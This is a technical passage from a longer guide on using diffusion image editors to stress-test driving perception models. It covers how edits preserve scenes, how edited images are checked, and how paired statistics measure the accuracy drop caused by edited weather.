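The number ᾱₜ sets the mixture of image and noise, and falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases. At ᾱₜ = 0.81, the image has a weight of 0.9 and the noise 0.44, so the scene is still easy to recognise. At ᾱₜ = 0.01, the weights are 0.1 and 0.995, and almost nothing of the scene remains. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and a caption, and learns to estimate the noise. It can do this well only by picking up regularities in the images, for example that lane markings continue in a line and that a car has a shadow beneath it.

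To generate a new image, the software starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the image, and the software removes a little of it. They repeat this, often for tens of steps. The early steps set the layout, and the later ones fill in texture.

The caption steers the result through a method called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one estimate with the caption and one without it, and the software combines them:

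ε = ε(no caption) + w · (ε(caption) − ε(no caption))

When w = 1, this is the estimate with the caption. A larger w exaggerates the caption's effect, so "heavy snow" produces a more obviously snowy picture but often loses some of the other content.

Many of these models work on a compressed version of the image, which a second network expands into pixels at the end. This saves a lot of computation, but compressing and expanding a photograph can alter small details even without an edit. A control edit measures the harm from this step.

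### Keeping the rest of the scene in place

A stress test for snow needs an image of the same street with snow added and the same pedestrian at the same kerb. A diffusion model given only the caption "a street in snow" will generate a different street, but there are several ways to preserve the original scene.

The simplest method is to add noise to the photograph, without obscuring it completely, and then remove the noise under the new caption. In *RadEdit*, a method for editing chest X-rays, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trace this approach to SDEdit, which used it to turn sketches into realistic images. More noise makes the edit stronger but also does more damage to the scene. A little noise preserves the pedestrian but may leave the verge green, while a lot turns the verge white but may turn the pedestrian into somebody else or remove them. A tester who uses the amount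 of noise as a severity scale therefore also increases the confounding changes as severity rises.

Inversion is more precise. It finds the noise from which the model would reproduce the original photograph, then reruns the model from that noise with a different caption. The older form, DDIM inversion, can still change the shape or position of objects unrelated to the edit. A newer form, DDPM inversion, preserves the structure better by using separate noise at every level and storing the corrections needed to get from each level to the next.

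Editors can also reuse the network's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the image relates to the other parts and to each word of the caption. If the editor saves these maps, or other internal activations, while processing the original and inserts them while generating the edited version, the road and the cars tend to stay in the same places. Giving the network a depth or edge map of the photograph also helps preserve the layout, but these maps contain no colours or textures, so a red car can turn blue. They also hinder edits that should change the geometry, such as adding a snowbank, which has a different outline from the kerb underneath it.

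A mask is the most direct way to protect the rest of the image. It marks the region to edit, and the software restores the original everywhere else. This often leaves a visible seam, and it doesn't protect anything inside the marked region that should stay.

### RadEdit's two masks

Pérez-García and colleagues wanted to test classifiers that detect a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a classifier can score well by detecting the drain instead. Exposing this requires X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax. Such images make up only 1% of the CANDID-PTX dataset, and the real test set contained 16 of them.

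Ordinary editors are poorly suited to making more of these images because they have learned the same association. When Pérez-García and colleagues used LANCE, a text-only editing method, to remove a pneumothorax, it could also remove the chest drain.

RadEdit prevents this with two masks. The edit mask covers the pneumothorax and the keep mask covers the drain. RadEdit first applies DDPM inversion, which stores a noisy version of the original X-ray at every noise level. It then removes the noise in steps. Inside the edit mask, it uses very strong guidance (w = 15) from the caption "No acute cardiopulmonary process", which radiologists use for a normal X-ray. Outside the edit mask, the network estimates the noise without a caption. After each step, RadEdit overwrites the area under the keep mask with the stored version of the original at that noise level.

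The area outside both masks can change a little, so the tissue around the edit blends in without a seam. Because the overwriting comes last, the keep mask takes precedence wherever the two overlap. If a drain runs through the pneumothorax, a strip of the original image would therefore remain around it, possibly with some of the disease. Pérez-García and colleagues assume that such overlaps are mostly small.

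After discarding poor edits, the researchers had 628 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax. A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX scored 93.3% on the ordinary test set and 17.9% on the edited images. None of the edited images should contain a pneumothorax, so the classifier wrongly detected one in about 82% of them. The edits might have left traces of the disease or other flaws, so the researchers also tested a second classifier that had learned to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain. It scored 93.7% on the ordinary images and 81.7% on the edited ones. Editing flaws may explain some of the second classifier's smaller drop, but they can hardly explain why the first classifier failed on most of the edited images.

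In a separate experiment, the team measured how well different editors preserve the outline of the lungs. They edited images of healthy lungs to add fluid, had a segmentation model trace the outline, and scored its overlap with the original label from 0 to 100. The unedited images scored 95.5. LANCE with DDPM inversion scored 80.1, RadEdit with the older inversion 86.2, and RadEdit with DDPM inversion 93.9. The masks and the newer inversion both clearly improved the overlap.

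RadEdit needs masks that someone has drawn. DiffEdit, another editor, predicted masks from the captions, but they scored only 18.4 out of 100 for overlap with the doctors' outlines. RadEdit also cannot make edits that should move a label. For example, an enlarged heart would push into the lungs and change their outline.

Driving images have the same problem. Cyclists are rare in photographs of snowstorms, so an editor that adds a snowstorm may delete a cyclist. A keep mask would preserve the cyclist, but it would also block the snow that should fall between the cyclist and the camera. Masks are better suited to changing a background or a material than to adding weather that appears in front of everything.

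### Driving editors in 2026

Recent image editors for driving scenes are trained to learn which parts of a street to leave unchanged. *HorizonWeaver* (Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) combines text with a new kind of mask, the LangMask. An ordinary mask only marks where to edit, but a LangMask also stores a numerical code for an instruction, such as "replace the car with a blue truck", at every pixel inside an object's box. Vehicles in a crowded street can therefore have different instructions. For a change of weather, season or time of day, the mask stays blank and the text describes the whole scene.

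Training such an editor requires pairs of images that show one place in two conditions. Soroco and colleagues matched camera positions and angles to find real pairs in Boreas, a set of recordings from a car that drove the same route in different seasons. Traffic differed on every drive, so the instructions for these pairs also include removing every road user and inserting new ones. They made more pairs by altering real photographs with another editor. In most of these, the altered image is the input and the real photograph is the target, so HorizonWeaver learns to produce images that look like photographs. Automatic filters rejected 44% of the altered images.

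Three training objectives discourage unwanted changes. The first requires the model to return its input when the mask is blank and there is no change to make. The second requires it to recover the original image after an edit and the reverse edit. Both would reward a model that never edits anything, so the third compares the output with the requested description.

HorizonWeaver's performance depends on the test. On whole-scene edits of altered photographs from a dataset kept out of training, its average pixel error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for Qwen-Image-Edit, a much larger general editor. But the image pairs in that test came from the same kind of pipeline as much of HorizonWeaver's training data. On real pairs from Boreas, Qwen's pixel error was slightly lower (0.187, compared with 0.196), while HorizonWeaver did better on two measures of overall similarity. HorizonWeaver is also trained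 on images of only 512 × 512 pixels, which is coarse for showing distant pedestrians.

HorizonWeaver edits single images. To make video, Soroco and colleagues pass the edited first frame to a separate video generator. A tracker or planner takes a sequence of frames, so if a parked car changes colour from one frame to another, the change may cause an error that a tester would blame on the added snow.

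*RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) edits whole videos. It adapts a driving world model, a video generator trained on road scenes, so that the model takes both the original clip and the instruction and removes the noise from a block of frames together. For longer videos, the last frame of one block helps start the next.

No one has filmed the same traffic in sunshine and in snow, so the team took 4,000 real clips of rain, snow and fog and made a clear version of each. An image editor removed the weather from the first frame, and a second generator spread the clear look to the other frames using depth and edge maps. The researchers first blanked out puddles and snow-covered areas in those maps, because the generator would otherwise have put them back. They then trained RealWeather to turn the artificial clear clips into the real bad-weather ones. The model therefore learned to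 produce splashes and reflections from real footage, and any flaws in the artificial clips were in its input.

But real sunny videos contain glare and motion blur, which the artificial clips lacked, and the first version of the model sometimes turned bright patches into strange precipitation. Ning and colleagues therefore trained the model in the opposite direction, from bad weather to real clear video. They used it to make more realistic clear clips, then trained on those.

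A final stage of training rewards the model for keeping lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in place. A segmentation model outlines them in the original image and in the model's output, and the reward is the overlap between the two. This raised the average overlap from 0.54 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers gave the reward only while the model ran without a weather instruction, because snow hides lane markings from the segmentation model. The training therefore encourages faithful copying in general, but doesn't directly test whether a pedestrian is still there after an edit to heavy snow. Because the average overlap is 0.69, testers should not assume that the original labels still fit the edited images.

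RealWeather scored 0.91 on a measure of consistency between neighbouring frames, while four other video methods scored between 0.83 and 0.90. The measure compares summaries of whole frames, so it could miss flicker on a small, distant figure.

RealWeather users can set the severity of the weather only by describing it in words, and they cannot confine snow to the pavement, which a 3D reconstruction could do. It is also slow, producing about 2.5 frames per second on eight data-centre processors. A 20-second clip at 25 frames per second therefore takes about 200 seconds, which is about 27 minutes of processor time across all eight. HorizonWeaver takes less than 5 seconds per image on one such processor, and Qwen-Image-Edit takes about a minute.

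A team can use different methods for different conditions. The physical model suits fog with a stated visibility, while a generative editor may be worth its risks for adding snow to the ground. The realism ratings below are approximate, and a team has to check them on its own images.

| Method | Realism | Control of severity | Label safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filter | Good for noise and blur, poor for weather | Repeatable levels without physical units | High, unless the filter moves pixels | Very low |
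| Physical fog | Good for overcast daytime scenes | Visibility in metres | High, until the fog hides the object | Low once distances are available |
| Physical rain and snow | Better for streaks and flakes than for wet or covered ground | Rainfall, water depth, snow depth | High for streaks; snow cover can hide or misplace things | Moderate; surface effects may need a 3D reconstruction |
| 3D rendering | Consistent light and materials, but a rendered look | Every setting | Exact labels | High for the first scene, low for each further image |
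| Diffusion editing by text | Often high | Wording and guidance strength | Low; objects may move or vanish | Seconds to a minute per image |
| Diffusion editing with edit and keep masks | High for image types the model has learned | Wording, guidance strength and size of the edited area | Good inside the keep mask | As above, plus drawing the masks |
| Generative video editing | High, including splashes and reflections | Wording | Moderate; lanes and road users may shift | About 27 processor-minutes for 20 seconds of video |

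## Checking the edited images before using them

Before an edited image is used in a stress test, a person or a program has to check that the object the system should detect is still there, that the intended change is present, and that nothing else has changed. An editing tool asked to add snow may delete the pedestrian, leave the road looking dry, or turn noon into dusk.

Losing the labeled object distorts the result most directly, because the image is still scored against its original label. Suppose an editor adds snow to 1,000 photographs of pedestrians and loses the pedestrian in 8% of them. The model finds the pedestrian in 90% of the 920 valid images, or 828. It correctly reports nobody in the other 80, but these are counted as errors. Measured accuracy is therefore 82.8% instead of 90%, so 7.2 points of the apparent harm come from the editor. The distortion is much larger among the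 failures, where 80 of the 172 counted errors (47%) are images with no pedestrian.

Stronger edits may erase more objects, which makes a model look more sensitive to severity than it is. If the editor erases 2% of pedestrians in light snow and 15% in heavy snow, a model that finds 90% of the remaining pedestrians in both would have its measured detection rate fall from 88.2% to 76.5%. The test understates the harm if some of the "snowy" images contain no snow, because the model does about as well on them as on the originals. These two errors can cancel out in the average, so a believable drop in accuracy does not show that the images are sound.

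### The empty plates

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested how well a standard classifier trained on ImageNet recognises plates lying in grass. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and the classifier was right on only 2% of the results. This low accuracy can't be attributed to the grass alone, because the generator also made an unintended change to the images.

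But the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, and Stable Diffusion's plates were almost all empty, even when the prompt did not mention grass. When the researchers generated plates that matched ImageNet's, accuracy was 90% without a stated background and 75% in grass. They then generated matched plates that were empty, and accuracy fell to 6%. The missing food was therefore the main cause of the 2% result, and grass alone lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

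All of these figures come from generated images, so a flaw in the generator could still have affected them. To confirm the explanation, Vendrow and colleagues photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass, and ran the classifier on the photographs. These photographs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the four combinations separate the effect of the food from the effect of the grass. Most teams could check a suspicious result about backgrounds or materials the same way in an afternoon with a camera.

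Their method for matching the generated plates to ImageNet is textual inversion, which teaches the generator a new word. A text-to-image model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Textual inversion adds an invented word, S, and searches for the embedding v that best describes a given set of photographs. The software repeats the diffusion model's training task on ImageNet's plate photographs, with the prompt "a photo of a S", but adjusts only v. In the notation used above, it looks for the v that minimises the average of

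‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, v)‖²

where ε̂ is the model's estimate of the added noise ε. After 3,000 such adjustments, S stands for a plate as it appears in ImageNet, usually with food, and the prompt "a photo of a S in the grass" moves that kind of plate outdoors. Vendrow and colleagues learned one word for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The learned word, S, can pick up anything the photographs have in common. If every plate in the training set stood on a tablecloth, S might add a tablecloth to the images with grass. Textual inversion also matches a class of objects rather than a particular photograph, so the images with and without grass show different plates and are not original–edited pairs.

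An editor that starts from a photograph keeps the plate but can introduce confounding changes. For example, it may delete a cyclist while adding a snowstorm. The tester has to decide in advance which accompanying changes belong to the condition being tested. A grey sky is a normal part of snowfall, but removing half the pedestrians changes the task.

### What a jury of models accepts

In the March 2026 comparison mentioned earlier, Ruck and colleagues tested two rule-based libraries, imgaug and albumentations, and four generative editors on the same 40 driving photographs and four conditions (fog, rain, snow and night). Three vision-language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the edits. Each judge saw the original next to the edited image and accepted the edit only if the new condition looked real and the rest of the scene was preserved. Each method received about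 480 verdicts.

| Method | Share accepted | Rejections for appearance only | Rejections for changed content only | Distance from real bad-weather images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 0.948 | 28.0% | 66.7% | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.902 | 58.2% | 36.2% | 57.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.858 | 17.6% | 74.0% | 46.5 |
| Flux Kontext | 0.626 | 77.7% | 1.3% | 99.9 |
| imgaug | 0.263 | 97.5% | 0.0% | 201.5 |
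| albumentations | 0.242 | 82.1% | 0.7% | 299.6 |

The rule-based libraries did much better on fog, where the jury accepted 62% of imgaug's images and 64% of albumentations'. The jury accepted only 3% of albumentations' snow images.

The researchers also showed the jury 40 real photographs of each condition to find out how strict it was. It accepted 100% of the night photographs, 99.2% of the fog, 93.3% of the rain and 91.7% of the snow. Some of the rejected photographs may show only a light drizzle or a thin layer of snow. Qwen's snow images scored 92.5%, which is only one verdict out of 120 more than real snow. The comparison is also uneven, because the judges saw each real photograph alone and assessed only the weather, and an editor can score well by making the weather more obvious than it usually is.

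The judges agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o but only 0.37 and 0.45 between Gemini and the other two. Gemini accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 43.8% of the edited ones, while the other two each accepted over 70% of the edited ones. Gemini may be detecting flaws that the others miss. The absolute scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of judges. GPT-Image-1 scored 0.975 with Claude and GPT-4o as the jury and 0.625 with Gemini alone. The ranking of the four generative editors stayed the same, so the scores are more useful for choosing an editor than for certifying its images.

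Ruck and colleagues also had language models sort the judges' written reasons for rejection. When the jury rejected an imgaug image, it almost always cited fake-looking weather and never cited changed content alone. For GPT-Image-1 and Qwen, most rejections concerned changed content in a scene that otherwise looked real. In one of Qwen's fog images, a black car and a white van had disappeared. This error is especially awkward in fog, because a tester who sees that the detector missed the van may assume that the fog hid it.

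The researchers describe this as a trade-off between rule-based and generative methods, but Gemini and Flux don't fit the pattern, since most rejections of their images were for appearance. The percentages also depend on how many images the jury rejected. Qwen had only about 25 rejections, so changed content came up in about 3.5% of all verdicts on its images. For GPT-Image-1 it was about 11%, which is worse than the 8% in the lost-pedestrian example.

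### Distance from real bad weather

The last column of the table comes from a second check, which involves no judge. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, converts each image into an embedding, and similar images tend to get similar embeddings. For each condition, the researchers described the embeddings of real photographs by their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which records how widely they spread in each direction. The distance of an edited image with embedding x is then

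d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the spread so that an unusual value counts for little if real photographs also vary a lot in that direction. The researchers then subtracted the distance to all the bad-weather photographs taken together from d(x), which largely cancels features that every street scene shares. Real photographs left out of the calculation had average scores between 0.2 and 3.2.

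This check mostly agrees with the jury. Images from all four generative editors were closer to real bad weather than those from either rule-based library. At night, however, the two measures conflict. Flux made some scenes almost or completely black, and all three judges rejected them, yet their distances were only 92 to 142. All three judges accepted night images from Gemini and Qwen with a visible street and plausible lamps, but these had distances of 337 to 406. CLIP's embedding may depend heavily on overall brightness, which would make a black image resemble night in general. A filter that kept only images below a distance of 200 would keep the black images and discard the usable ones.

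Rain produced a similar error. Some rule-based images had only a blue tint, with no drops or wet surfaces, but still scored as close to real rain. Ruck and colleagues conclude that the jury is more reliable when the two measures disagree. That is hard to dispute for the black images, but they looked only at the most extreme disagreements and relied on their own inspection, since the study had no independent human raters.

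### Why looking real is not enough

An edited image can look real to every judge and still affect a perception system differently from a real photograph of the same condition. The network may respond to a faint texture left by the editor that people do not notice. It may also be unaffected by a flaw that people find obvious, in which case a crude image would give the right result. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), people rated simulated road images almost as natural as real ones, at 3.89 on average compared with 3.98, but lane detectors still performed differently on the two.

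*Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several ways a synthetic image can match a real one. The pixels can be similar, the model's outputs can be similar, or the model can base its output on the same parts of the scene. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a steering model might turn left on a real street because of a pedestrian ahead, and turn left in the synthetic copy because it misread a sign. The outputs match, but if the next test moves the pedestrian, the model may behave differently in the two scenes.

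Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in a later study, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They took 96 real street photographs and had ten image generators make a synthetic counterpart of each. They ran three driving models on the images: one predicts the steering angle, one marks the drivable area and one marks the lane lines. For each image, their software looked for a small change to the pixels that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The places where the pixels had to change most form a map of the evidence behind the output. The software then compared the map for each real photograph with the map for its synthetic counterpart.

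Of the 2,880 combinations of photograph, generator and model, 426 (15%) ranked high for similarity of appearance and agreement of outputs, but also for difference in evidence. When the researchers repeated the comparison on 60 photographs from other scenes, the correlation between agreement of outputs and difference in evidence was close to zero for all three models (−0.07 to −0.02). Similarity of appearance was also nearly unrelated to difference in evidence for steering and lane lines. For the drivable area, the correlation was moderate (−0.41), so images that looked more alike tended to produce more similar evidence.

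The size of the problem is uncertain. The method for mapping the evidence is noisy, as the researchers acknowledge, and noise alone would push a correlation towards zero. They did show that the method can detect a difference in evidence they planted deliberately. The count of 426 cases also depends on the researchers' cutoff between high and low ranks. The experiment compared copies of ordinary scenes, not edits that add weather. According to the 2025 paper, a close match to one real frame is not necessarily the goal when a test deliberately changes the weather.

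The direct way to test a weather edit is to compare the model's drop in accuracy on the edited images with its drop on real images of the same weather. Without such real images, a control edit can at least show whether the editing tool itself lowers accuracy. Realism checks are worth doing because they catch errors such as night scenes that are entirely black or vans that have disappeared before anyone runs the model, but they cannot replace testing how the edits affect the model's accuracy.

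### What human reviewers catch

People are still the standard for judging whether an object remains recognisable, and their judgements can completely change what a result means. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that generate images to make a model fail. The paper's own method, HyNeA, attaches a small trainable network to a diffusion model. It generates an image from noise, runs the model under test on it, and adjusts the added network until the model gives a chosen wrong answer. A penalty discourages large changes to the image.

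HyNeA and an older method, GIFTbench, both changed the predictions of all three ImageNet classifiers every time, so their success rates don't distinguish them. Human raters judged that the original object was still present in 79% of HyNeA's images, 46% of GIFTbench's and 29% of those from a third method, Mimicry. When the object is gone, the new prediction may be reasonable. HyNeA's images also looked more realistic, scoring 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for GIFTbench and 0.39 for Mimicry.

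The human study was small, with 20 valid sets of answers, and the raters' agreement was only fair (kappa of 0.34). The raters saw 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry but only four from GIFTbench, which could produce just two of the ten classes. The 46% figure is therefore rough. Even for HyNeA, about a fifth of the apparent failures lacked clear confirmation that the object was still there. A method that searches for wrong answers is especially likely to collect such images, because removing the object is an easy way to change the answer.

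An image can also look natural but show the wrong thing. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) tested five generators on photographs of house numbers, starting from the digit 5. People judged 90% of the images from one generator, Sinvad, to be valid house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. Averaged over the five generators, 38% of the valid images kept their label. Reviewers therefore need to identify what an image shows as well as judge whether it looks real.

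Reviewers who see only the edited image, as suggested earlier for fog, can judge whether a pedestrian is still visible, but they need to see the original beside it to check that nothing else has changed. Ruck and colleagues' judges always saw both images, which suits checking for other changes better than judging visibility.

### What automatic filters catch

Human review of every image is rarely practical. At ten seconds per image, one person would need about 533 hours to check the 192,000 edited images in the earlier example of a full test plan. A jury of models can check that many and give written reasons, but its standards vary with the choice of judges. Similarity filters take less compute than a jury, and their mistakes depend on what they compare.

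Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to compare each generated image with two captions, one naming the object ("a photo of a dog") and one naming the change ("a photo in the snow"). They set the object threshold so that 80% of real ImageNet photographs of the class would pass. For the change, they looked at sample images with different scores and chose the lowest score at which every sample showed it. The filter kept 80% of the images meant to show grass, 73% for snow, 48% for rain and 30% for a person. In a separate check, crowd workers picked out the images that contained the object or the change, and they picked filtered images more often than unfiltered ones for both.

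93% of the generated images with no requested change passed the filter, a higher rate than for the real photographs used to set the threshold. A high score evidently shows that an image fits its caption, not that it is realistic. The filter may also remove small, partly hidden or oddly positioned objects, which are often difficult for a perception system.

Other filters compare an image with the model's training data. The 2022 study of test generators examined two that compress and rebuild each image, and reject it if the result is poor. They agreed with people 78% of the time. On handwritten digits, they rejected most of the images from one generator because the background was no longer plain black, although people could read the digits easily. This is a serious drawback for a stress test, because if the training data contains no snow, such a filter could reject the snowy images the tester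 wants to use. On ImageNet, the same filters accepted everything, including some images in which people saw no real object.

A filter can avoid this problem by checking only the content that matters for the task. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, edited simulator images to test lane-keeping systems. A segmentation model marked the road in the original and edited images, and the software discarded the edit if the two shapes differed too much. The filter's false-acceptance rate was as low as 3%. A stricter threshold would let through fewer bad edits but discard more good ones, and finding a valid edit would take longer. Between 52% and 99% of the edits were valid, depending on the editing method. The best method repainted only the road's surroundings. Because the filter checks only the road, it would accept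 an image from which a pedestrian had vanished, which is fine for testing lane-keeping but not for testing a pedestrian detector.

For edits to a single object, software can also measure where the pixels changed. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) locates the object, draws a mask around it with a small margin, and aligns the original and edited images to correct for slight shifts. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask and fewer than 30% of those outside it have changed. If it fails, the editor gets one more attempt, which succeeds about a fifth of the time. On 128 edits, the check agreed with one human reviewer 89.8% of the time and with another 95.3% of the time, while the two reviewers agreed with each other 86.7% of the time.

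The 30% limit is loose, however. A distant pedestrian may cover less than 1% of a street photograph, so an edit to a parked car could delete the pedestrian and still pass. The check also does not work for edits that add snow or nightfall, which are supposed to change most of the image. For those, a tester can run an object detector on both images and compare the results, but the detector should not be the model under test. If that model misses a pedestrian in the snow, the filter would discard an image that exposes a real failure.

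Weissl and colleagues found that another automatic measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), closely tracked human ratings of realism across settings of HyNeA, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Because FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, it can help choose a generator's settings but cannot identify individual faulty images, such as one in a hundred that has lost its pedestrian.

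### Correcting for the images that remain

Filters and juries always let some bad edits through, but people can estimate how many by reviewing a random sample of the images that passed. If v is the share of images that have lost the object, and the test counts all of them as errors, the accuracy on valid images is

accuracy on valid images = measured accuracy / (1 − v)

In the opening example, this gives 0.828 / 0.92 = 90%. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if reviewers find no bad edits among 200, the true share of bad edits could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

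Reviewing only the failures does not correct the score, even though bad edits collect there, but it is a good way to find examples for engineers. If an edit removes a pedestrian that the label still lists, a model that reports a pedestrian is marked correct, and a review of the failures will miss the mistake. Two models also fail on different images, so discarding bad edits only from each model's failures would leave them with different test sets.

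Discarding images also changes the comparison with the originals. Suppose a model finds the pedestrian in 940 of 1,000 original photographs, and a filter rejects 200 of the edited versions, mostly ones with small, distant pedestrians. If the model found the pedestrian in 160 of the 200 corresponding originals, it found 780 of the other 800, or 97.5%. If it finds 720 of those 800 after the edit, or 90%, its accuracy has dropped by 7.5 points. A tester who compared the 90% with the original 94% would report a drop of only 4 points. Even the correct figure gives little information about distant pedestrians, because the filter removed most of them.

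## Measuring how much an edit harms a model

Suppose a tester has 1,000 checked pairs, each made up of a clear-day photograph and the same photograph with snow added. A classifier is right on 950 of the originals and 880 of the edited versions, so its accuracy drops by 7 percentage points, from 95% to 88%. If the tester had instead used 1,000 clear photographs and 1,000 unrelated snowy ones, one set might have happened to contain more half-hidden or distant pedestrians, which would have affected the measured drop. Pairing removes much of this chance difference because a pedestrian who is half-hidden in the original is also half-hidden in the edited version.

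### A thousand pairs, worked through

Pairs also show which answers changed:

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 860 | 90 | 950 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The edit broke 90 answers and repaired 20, which again gives a drop of (90 − 20) / 1,000, or 7 points. The two accuracies alone are consistent with anywhere from 70 to 120 broken answers. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also divide the pairs that are wrong both times by whether the wrong answer changed. If a classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a post in the clear photograph and for a bin in the snowy one, the snow changed its answer without changing the accuracy.

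To find the uncertainty, the tester scores each pair 1 if the edit broke the answer, −1 if it repaired it, and 0 otherwise. With b broken answers, c repaired ones and n pairs:

drop = (b − c) / n = 0.07

variance of the scores = (b + c) / n − drop² = 0.11 − 0.0049 = 0.1051

standard error = √(0.1051 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0103

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the drop is 7 ± 2 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 images, the per-image variances add up to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1531, and the interval widens to ±2.4 points. Each set would need about 1,460 images to match the precision of the 1,000 pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, recommends the paired calculation whenever practical.

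The gain from pairing depends on how closely a model's success on the edited image follows its success on the original. Across 44 image classifiers, Wei and colleagues found that pairing reduced the standard error by about 40% for digital corruptions. On existing datasets of images re-photographed from screens and prints, the reduction was less than 10% under the harshest conditions. The classifiers got almost all of those photographs wrong, so knowing whether the original was easy helped very little.

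McNemar's test asks whether the edit did any net harm at all. It ignores the 890 pairs whose correctness did not change. If snow made no difference, each of the other 110 would be equally likely to be a broken answer or a repaired one, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 70² / 110 ≈ 44.5

By chance alone, this statistic would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of tests and reach 44.5 in fewer than one in a billion.

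The same quantities determine how many pairs a tester needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for this number, which comes to 7.85 × variance / drop² for an 80% chance of detecting a drop at the usual 5% level. If snow changes the correctness of 6% of answers and the net drop is 2 points, the tester needs about 1,170 pairs. About 170 would be enough for the 7-point drop.

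*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that these intervals are unreliable for small tests, including paired comparisons. Suppose an edit breaks 4 answers out of 50 and repairs none. This is weak evidence of harm, because if the edit were equally likely to break or repair an answer, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight. Yet the formula above gives a drop of 8 ± 7.5 points, which excludes zero. When so few answers change, the tester should calculate this probability exactly.

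The formula also assumes the pairs are independent. If the 1,000 pairs are 20 frames from each of 50 videos, a pedestrian who disappears in one frame will probably disappear in the next. If scores from the same video have a correlation of 0.3, the interval grows from ±2 to about ±5 points. The same problem arises when a tester makes several edits of one photograph. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* handles such groups with a clustered standard error, which the tester can calculate directly from the pair scores.

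### Subtracting the harm done by the editor

The 7-point drop still includes any damage from the editing tool. To estimate that damage, the tester makes a control edit of each photograph, using the same tool but without asking for snow. Suppose the classifier is right on 93% of the control images. The tool alone then lowers accuracy by 95 − 93 = 2 points, and the snow accounts for about 93 − 88 = 5 of the 7 points. The tester can put an interval on this figure by pairing each control image with its snowy version. If the classifier is right on only the control image in 75 pairs and on only the snowy image in 25, the estimated effect of the snow is 5 ± 1.9 points.

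The subtraction assumes that the two effects add:

measured drop = harm from the tool + harm from the snow

This estimate may be too low or too high. If the tool mostly degrades faint, distant pedestrians that snow would have hidden anyway, snow without the tool might cause a drop of nearly 7 points. If the tool's slight blurring matters mainly when the contrast is already low, snow alone might cause a drop of less than 5. The control may also change the photograph too little, because an editor with nothing to change can return a near copy, whereas adding snow makes it redraw the whole street.

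In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to change the backgrounds of animal photographs, with a mask that kept the animal in place. For the control images, they added noise to the photographs and removed it without steering the background towards anything. The standard classifier ResNet-50 lost 1.97 points of accuracy on the control images and 13.35 on images with more complex backgrounds. CLIP, used as a classifier without further training, lost 4.88 and 15.28 points.

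Li and colleagues call the tool's harm negligible beside the harm from the edits, but it makes up almost a third of CLIP's drop. Subtracting it also makes CLIP appear less sensitive to backgrounds than ResNet-50 instead of more, with a loss of 10.4 points compared with 11.4. That one-point difference may not mean much, but a tester who skipped the control would have been fairly confident that CLIP was the more sensitive model.

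Driving simulators that rebuild scenes from real footage need the same check. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) compares two driving models on 14 original sequences and on re-rendered versions with nothing changed. UniAD detected objects almost equally well in both, while VAD scored about 3 points lower on the re-rendered frames. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) also reports that the gap between real and re-rendered images differs between models and tasks, so a tester has to run this check on every model in the comparison.

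A more demanding control is to have the editor make a real change that should not affect the model's answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses Qwen-Image-Edit to remove an object from a photograph, then measures how much vision-language models' answer probabilities change. They changed more than in a control where the editor had to preserve the image. The paper also sorts the removals by whether the object was relevant to the question. Removing an irrelevant object forces the editor to repaint part of the scene, so it can reveal damage that a near-copy would not. For snow edits, a comparable control might repaint the road surface in a slightly different grey.

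### What the average hides

The same 7-point drop can be a nuisance or a serious danger, depending on which pedestrians the model misses. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 pedestrians are close enough that the car must brake for them at once, and the other 850 are further away. Snow could make the model miss 70 more of the distant pedestrians and no more of the near ones. It could also make the model miss 30 more near pedestrians and 40 more distant ones, which is a 20-point drop in the group where misses are most dangerous. A tester who wants to report the near group separately needs more pairs, because with only 150 the interval around that 20-point drop is roughly ±7 points.

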